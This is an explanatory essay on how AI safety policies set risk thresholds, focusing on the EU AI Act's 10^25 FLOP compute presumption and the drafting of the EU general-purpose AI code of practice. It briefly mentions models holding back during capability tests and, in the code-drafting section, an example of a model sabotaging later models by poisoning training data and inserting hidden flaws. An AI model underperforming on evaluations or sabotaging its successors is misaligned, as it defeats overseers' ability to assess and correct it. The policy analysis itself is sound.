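# How AI safety policies are drafted and their thresholds set

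## Who writes AI safety policies and what a threshold is

An AI safety policy sets out when an AI model is too dangerous to train, release or use without further protection, and what its developer must do at that point. These policies cover general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. The policies most often address three dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over a model.

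Anthropic and OpenAI, two US developers, published their first AI safety policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. That year, the European Union also adopted its AI Act, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set their own thresholds.

Much of the text in these documents sets out who runs the tests, who reports to whom, and how often someone reviews the policy. Whether a particular model is released depends on the threshold, a stated level that triggers a duty, a safeguard or a halt. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, restricting who has access, or securing the model's files against theft.

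### Four kinds of author

A developer's own safety policy, called a safety framework, is a published document that states which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches the thresholds set for them. The company's staff write the first draft, outsiders comment if the company asks them to, and the management or the board adopts the final version. Outsiders have no vote on the thresholds, and the company can amend the framework later, so on its own a framework binds the company about as firmly as any public promise. However, regulators have begun to attach legal consequences to these frameworks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), an EU code, commits every company that signs it to keep a "state-of-the-art" framework. The company must justify in the framework how it decides which risks are acceptable, and must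 give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, within five business days of confirming the framework.

Legislatures write the texts that bind everyone. In the EU, the Commission drafts a proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments amend and adopt. In the United States, a member of Congress or of a state legislature introduces a bill. Anyone may lobby, and committees hear witnesses, but elected politicians and governments decide. Few of the politicians are engineers. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung list three ways lawmakers deal with this in other fields: they write the safety requirements into the statute, hand the choice to an agency, or point to technical standards that a private body has already developed. Since 1985, the European Ombudsman explains, EU legislators have confined themselves to "essential requirements"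 and left the technical detail to standards. Legislatures therefore often write the least specific texts, even though they have the most power to bind.

A regulator can also appoint experts to do the writing, as the European Commission did for the EU's code of practice. The code is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the chapter on safety and security, the Commission picked three chairs and six vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with its *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe nine months of work and several rounds of drafting, with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts.

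The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, rather than the nine, decided whether the text was good enough. They confirmed the code as adequate, as the European Commission notes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves its compliance by other means, though following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

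In Europe, three organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, develop standards that support EU law. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its members as experts from industry, society and academia, who apply through their own country's standards body. These experts write the first draft. National bodies send written comments, the drafters answer each one (a stage known as comment resolution), and the committee seeks consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Consensus does not require unanimity, but a determined minority can delay a text for a long time.

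A finished standard is also voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to follow it. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the product as meeting the law unless they can show otherwise. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* shows that the presumption covers only the requirements the standard covers, so the company must prove in some other way that it meets any requirement the committee leaves out.

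O'Keefe and colleagues see several advantages in this arrangement, including open participation, rights of appeal and quicker updates than legislation allows. They also note that industry employees are heavily represented on the committees, the process is slow, democratic accountability is weak, and a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars.

The people who do this work are a small group, and they move between different kinds of drafting. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the EU code, co-wrote the post just cited and one of the main papers on the theory of thresholds, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, is the first author of a long review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). This section relies on both works, but neither is fully independent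 of the drafting process.

### One danger, four thresholds

Koessler and colleagues separate thresholds by what they measure: computing power, capability or risk. Statutes add a fourth measure, the amount of harm. Suppose that drafters fear a model will help criminals to attack computer networks. They could write any of these clauses, whose wording is invented here except for the first number:

- As a compute threshold: the duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.
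- As a capability threshold: the duties apply to any model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended network without expert help.
- As a risk threshold: no developer may release a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.
- As a harm threshold: a "catastrophic event" is a cyberattack that kills 100 people or causes a billion dollars of damage.

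The compute clause is based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and does not mention cyberattacks. A FLOP is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but the EU's number is a cumulative total. The measure is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it without examining the model.

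Training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same compute, so a model below the threshold next year may be more capable than one above it today. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

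Applying the capability clause requires testing the model. Testers might give it a practice network and see whether it can break in. They can do this before release, and the result bears on the danger the drafters had in mind. Tests often compare people working with the model to people working without it, to measure uplift, the extra ability the model gives a person. Success is good evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it poor tools, or the model may have held back. The EU code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability.

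Even a perfect capability test can't show how much damage a capability will cause, because that also depends on how many criminals want to use it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well their targets defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold stricter than the danger warrants. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the usual practice and made the same criticism. They added that capability tests are poorly suited to harms such as discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights, which performance on a task does not reveal.

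Risk, in this literature, is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and the risk clause sets a limit on both. In another invented example, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 2 per cent a year. If the new model would raise it to 2.5 per cent, the developer may go ahead, and society carries an extra expected loss of 5 million dollars a year. If the model would raise it to 3.5 per cent, the extra expected loss is 15 million dollars a year, and the developer must add safeguards and estimate the risk again. The clause addresses what the public cares about and puts different dangers on one scale, so drafters can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard.

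But nobody can reliably estimate the 2 per cent and the 3.5 per cent, because attacks of this size are rare, the models are new, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to find a low number. The clause is also weak because the word "raises" presupposes a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers measure a model's added risk against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and its competitors' models. If each release may add a little risk to the last one, the total can rise a long way without any developer crossing a threshold.

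The harm clause specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. It is the easiest of the four to apply after a disaster, since investigators can count the dead and add up the losses, although they may still dispute how much the model contributed to the damage. It is much less useful before a release, because almost any capable model might conceivably play some part in a billion-dollar attack. Drafters therefore have to specify how probable or how direct the connection must be, which makes the clause a risk threshold, usually expressed with an adjective instead of a percentage.

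Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to combine these measures. A company would first decide how much risk it will accept, then trace the paths by which a model could lead to harm. In a simple cyberattack example from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately equipped gang uses AI to harvest the email addresses of small firms, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. From such a path, the company would work back to the level of ability at which the risk exceeds its limit. That level becomes the capability threshold that staff test for. The risk estimate helps set the threshold but does not alone decide whether a model is released. This seems a sensible compromise while risk estimates are so poor, though it also makes the least reliable number less visible, so fewer people will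 question it.

### Number, description or deferral

After choosing a measure, drafters still have to set the level, and their work can end in three ways. They may fix a number, as EU legislators did with computing power. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text, current to July 2026) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so falls under the Act's stricter duties.

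Drafters may describe a threshold in words rather than numbers. The EU code defines the danger of cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Readers must judge for themselves what counts as "large-scale" or "significantly". The same chapter of the code does use numbers to describe the outside attackers against whom a company should protect its own systems. It specifies a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the operation.

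Drafters may also defer a decision to a later text or to somebody else. Legislators who write essential requirements defer to a standards committee. The EU code defers to the companies. Under its Measure 4.1, each provider defines its own tiers of risk, which must be measurable, rest on model capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The provider chooses how much risk to tolerate, but researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, stress that it has to define the tiers in advance, so that it cannot relax its tolerance when a release is near.

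One text can combine several of these outcomes. The 10^25 threshold is both a number and a deferral, because legislators described it as an initial threshold in recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, and instructed the Commission to amend it as technology changes. British nuclear regulators use two numbers with a description for the range between them. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

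### Estimate and judgement

Every threshold combines an estimate with a judgement. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have such a failure about once a century. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets this limit, but they can't test whether once a century is the right figure and once a decade is too often. Two experts may therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about where to set the limit.

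Koessler and colleagues break the judgement about how much risk to accept into three choices: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Cautious and hopeful drafters will choose differently, and a policy that gives only the resulting level doesn't show which choices led to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford, says one merit of explicit risk tiers is that they force people to decide how much risk they will accept. That may be why drafters so often prefer a description instead, since people who disagree about the level can all sign it.

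Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation a public agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to manufacturers. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are likewise the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk from AI, because the public would bear the harm and companies have strong reasons to find a risk acceptable after the fact. For now, though, the companies know the most about the models and have the staff to test them.

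Two questions follow for each case. Did the drafters argue over the estimate, the level of risk to accept, or a smaller matter of wording, the kind that, according to C. Northcote Parkinson's "law of triviality", takes up most of a committee's time? And who ultimately set the level?

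## The EU's computing-power threshold

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no special rules for models with many uses. Member-state governments, acting through the Council, added provisions on general-purpose systems in December 2022 but left most of the detail to the Commission. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for every developer of a "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a large general-purpose model. None of these texts had a compute threshold. Negotiators added one at the end of 2023 during the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the three institutions agree on a common text.

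### The negotiations of late 2023

Spain held the Council's presidency and led the search for a compromise. On 17 October it circulated a paper, seen by the Brussels news outlet Euractiv, with possible concessions on foundation models. Under this tiered plan, all foundation models would have some transparency duties and "very capable" ones would have more, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement written with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms.

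After a negotiating session on 24 October, a deal on tiered rules for foundation models seemed close, and Parliament gave up its plan to treat all such models alike. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the stricter duties would mainly have affected the leading providers, most of them outside Europe.

To set a boundary between tiers, Parliament's negotiators suggested a first set of criteria in early November for identifying the most powerful models, Euractiv reported. Meanwhile, the Spanish presidency worked on supervision. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the presidency's proposal of 7 November, under which only the Commission would investigate providers, and "high-impact" models would face adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

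Then, on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against the whole approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, described the three governments' alternative as "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Mistral AI, a French developer, complained loudly about the cost of compliance. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final round began on 6 December, and within days the negotiators agreed on a stricter tier for the most capable models.

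The politicians had three main options: duties for every foundation model, stricter duties for the most powerful, or self-regulation. They argued most loudly over which companies should have binding duties at all. It isn't clear from the public record who proposed 10^25, or whether the negotiators seriously considered other numbers.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives the main reason on record, which is that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models. That reason doesn't explain why the negotiators chose 10^25 rather than 10^26, the figure in a US executive order of October 2023.

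The negotiators may have chosen 10^25 FLOP because it is the nearest power of ten below the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2, from a smaller US company. If so, they based the threshold on the models available that winter, and nobody had to work out how much risk a model of that size would add.

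### How the presumption works

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that this level will rise as models improve. Crossing the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that a model has reached it. The Act therefore uses a fixed number as a proxy for a rising standard, and the proxy becomes less accurate unless somebody updates the number.

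Suppose a company plans a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It knows the approximate total in advance because it has to reserve the chips. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The company reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total in case later training pushes the model over it.

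When it notifies the Commission, the company can contest the classification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The company bears the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission will assess whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

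*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, treats high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for classification. Under this reading, which would help some providers, a model must also present systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission's guidelines leave room for a provider to accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but dispute that it poses systemic risk. The provider can't base that argument on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing.

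A challenge does not suspend the company's duties, which include testing the model and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

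Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

To change the threshold itself, the Commission would adopt a delegated act, which changes technical parts of a law without reopening the rest.

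### Working out a model's compute

The European Commission gives an approximate formula for large language models of the common "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

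Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The 70-billion-parameter model could also cross the threshold at its current size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

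A company can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chip achieves. The guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume a developer achieves half of it. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Compute used for safety tests does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that added only to the staff's knowledge. If a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, it may also leave out the compute used to train the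 larger model.

A provider's estimate of the computing power it used only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in its best judgement. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the exact threshold matters less than its legal form suggests.

### The 10^23 threshold and modified models

The Act also has lighter duties for all general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy, but its definition of "general-purpose" relies on phrases like "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

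The drafters explained how they arrived at this threshold. They started from recital 98 of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models of very roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations. One model with 600 million parameters had used more compute than another with 3.8 billion, because its developer had trained it on far more text. This is a good reason to prefer compute to parameter count as a measure.

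The European Commission took evidence from a public consultation and a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre. The consultation draft had a lower threshold, and its examples included several models below 10^23. Officials later dropped these examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained the models only for research, and a footnote records the reason for the change. Nothing similar seems to exist for 10^25, although far heavier duties depend on it.

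The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the stricter tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

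The threshold is relative because the same additional training takes more compute on a larger model. A company that crosses it by modifying a model from the stricter tier takes on the stricter duties itself. The Commission admits that few modifications cross the threshold, so most businesses that adapt a model to their own needs can ignore the rule for now.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

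In the guidelines, the Commission defends the use of training compute, an imperfect measure, because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number.

The better defence of a compute threshold is that a compute estimate can trigger an audit before the training run begins, when there is no model yet for a capability test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it.

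The claim that compute is easy to check is weaker. It is easy for the developer, who has the records, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify a reported figure or to establish that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. A regulator can demand documents and punish false statements, but it starts from the figure the company reports.

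Outsiders have even less information about how much compute a model used. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations might well be below the threshold.

Benchmark scores still rise with compute, but efficiency gains weaken the relationship. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose true compute it knew. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method also underestimates compute for some models, so these two cases don't prove much, but they are consistent with improvements in data and algorithms.

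Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, use extra computation, known as inference compute, on each question before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to approach the frontier while staying below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute at inference.

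The EU guidelines partly address reuse by requiring a developer that builds on existing weights (a model's trained parameters) to count the compute that produced them. Their treatment of distillation leaves a gap, because a small model can gain much of a large model's ability without inheriting its compute.

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is unlikely to catch specialised biology models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above that threshold and found none that a developer had publicly disclosed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it could help with certain steps towards a biological weapon. To do so, the Commission would first have to accept that a biology model is general-purpose, and its indicative test for that is whether a model can generate language,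 images or video.

The threshold misses all of these models, and it also catches a growing number that are no longer among the most advanced. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. The 33 came from a dozen developers and included Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, more than forty times as much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

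Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. In its central scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. A regulator that wants to cover only frontier models would therefore have to raise the threshold almost every year.

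A higher threshold would exempt older models that have fallen behind, but it would also exempt more of the new, efficient models that need less compute to reach a given ability. Compute therefore works best as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The Act allows closer review through challenge and designation, but both require the Commission to judge capabilities case by case, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

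### Attempts to change the number

Before the duties began to apply, France asked in a government paper for a revised threshold by 2 August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Industry lobbyists asked for a threshold of 10^26.

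In July 2025, the independent safety experts who had helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The experts feared dangerous models, but they agreed with governments that feared too much regulation that the threshold should rise, perhaps because a regulator with too many models to supervise serves neither group.

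The Commission moved slowly. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note in early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year, but postponed further work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

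The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 51. The European Commission's consolidated text, dated 27 July 2026, still has 10^25, and in September *Beyond Training* listed that figure as in force. No proposal for a new number appears to have been published. Enforcement therefore began with the threshold of December 2023, though providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline gives the Commission some time to raise the threshold before the full duties apply to many of the older models just above it.

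## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company whose model falls into the AI Act's stricter tier has four main duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Legislators left the detail to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025.

Article 56 also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged it inadequate. The Commission could do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that doesn't need a new law. A company that obstructed the code to avoid detailed rules therefore risked having the Commission impose them.

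### Who wrote the text

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 took part in the online opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model providers, companies that build products on other firms' models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. A separate public consultation drew 427 submissions.

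Participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models, and the others with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models with systemic risk. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and one of its criteria was that they had no financial interests at stake. They wrote the drafts, with organisational support and legal advice from the AI Office.

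Everyone else could speak at meetings or comment in writing. Respondents to the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) stated what kind of organisation they represented, which working groups they belonged to and which sections they wanted to discuss. The chairs received 354 replies on the first draft and 336 on the second.

Participants had to work quickly. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft, until noon on 28 November 2024, just under four weeks for the second, from 19 December to 15 January, and 19 days for the third, from 11 to 30 March. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October, before the first draft was published.

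Starting with the second draft, the chairs added notes explaining the main changes to each part of the text. These notes are the best public record of why the wording changed, because the chairs did not publish an answer to each comment, although a standards committee would. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late, without a fourth public draft.

### Risk tiers and acceptable risk

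The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) covered risk tiers in a single sentence. Companies that signed the code would have to sort a model's dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including at least one for risks that would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards.

Under that sentence, the chairs asked participants whether "severity" was the right word, since risk also depends on probability. They also asked what the tiers would be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. The point about wording was fair, but setting a threshold means deciding what the tiers should be, and the chairs proposed none themselves.

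In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs proposed that each company signing the code define and justify its own tiers for every systemic risk it identified. The company could base them on capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale of use, but every risk needed a tier at which it became "unacceptable".

This draft also came closest to a shared threshold. "Where possible", signatories would define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", and they would follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. Models that different companies placed in the third tier for cyberattacks, for example, would then have had roughly the same abilities, and officials could have seen whether one company was accepting a risk that another had refused.

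The chairs also tried performance indicators. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier and explained its choice, with a target of 100 per cent. A company could have met that target with badly chosen tiers. In March 2025 the chairs dropped all the indicators, explaining in several places that companies could game them.

The chairs removed the comparable scale at the same time. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), they explained that it contradicted companies' flexibility to define tiers differently. That was true, but reducing the flexibility would also have resolved the contradiction. The chairs also made tiers compulsory only for a short list of selected risks, after participants objected that tiers did not suit every risk.

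Other requirements became stricter. Tiers now had to be measurable, and a company had to explain how each one related to a harmful outcome. It also had to describe the conditions under which insufficient safeguards would stop it from going ahead with a model.

The third draft included two partial examples, whose content the chairs said they did not endorse. In one, a model reached the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if it could "completely automate" attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. Before its model reached that tier, the company would need a level of security that the draft acknowledged did not yet exist. In the other, a model sabotaged the development of later models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden flaws into the code that runs them.

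These examples show how specific a common threshold could have been and how much depends on single words. A model that did nine-tenths of a state hacking unit's work would stay below the cyber tier because it would not "completely" automate the attack.

The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, no longer requires a tier labelled unacceptable, but it does require at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Every tier must also refer to capabilities, which staff can test before release. The third draft would have let companies define a tier by a harmful outcome or scenario alone.

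The final code also sets a firmer duty to stop than the third draft did, though each company still decides when that duty applies. In the third draft's main commitment on acceptable risk, signatories promised to use their risk tiers "to inform" the decision to proceed. Under the final Measure 4.2, they may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

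Two companies could place the same ability in different tiers and both comply with the code, if they can justify their tiers. For example, if their models are equally good at finding flaws in software, one company might put this ability in its second tier, which requires it to limit access to vetted customers, while the other puts it in its first tier and releases the model to everyone. The code does not require them to explain why they differ.

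The chairs were more willing to set numbers for procedures. The minimum storage period for records of serious incidents rose from 12 months in the second draft to 36 months in the third, after participants called 12 months too short, and to five years in the final text. In the third draft, the chairs also dropped a six-monthly re-evaluation to avoid unnecessary work, but they later restored a similar duty for each company's most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. These numbers were probably easier to settle because no model's release depends on them.

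### The list of systemic risks

The list of risks shrank with each published draft. The November 2024 draft listed six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The chairs asked participants what should count as a systemic risk and whether to add AI-generated sexual abuse images.

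A month later they had merged automated research into "loss of human oversight", leaving five. They also narrowed the manipulation category. The first draft mentioned loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", while the second focused on election interference and coordinated campaigns. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that providers would still have a "significant margin" to decide whether a case amounted to election manipulation.

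The AI Office added a note to this part of the second draft, suggesting that some of the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. Its reason was that systemic risk is a legal concept that must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the code. The chairs were writing the text, but the AI Office could question whether a passage belonged in the code.

In March 2025 the chairs removed discrimination from the required list. Four risks remained: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chairs restored the name "loss of control" because participants found it clearer. Harmful manipulation now meant distorting people's decisions, particularly over the course of a conversation. The chairs moved threats to democratic processes to a second list, which also included discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. A company had to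 select a risk from the second list only if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and the company could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it.

The chairs said some of the risks they had removed were serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the EU's data protection law and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems. They also wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. Discrimination doesn't fit that description well, since a weak model can reject job applicants unfairly just as a strong one can.

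Civil society groups disagreed. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights, and that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that the code would be a poor model for later standards if it included fundamental rights only for information. The letter also cited a news report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the code.

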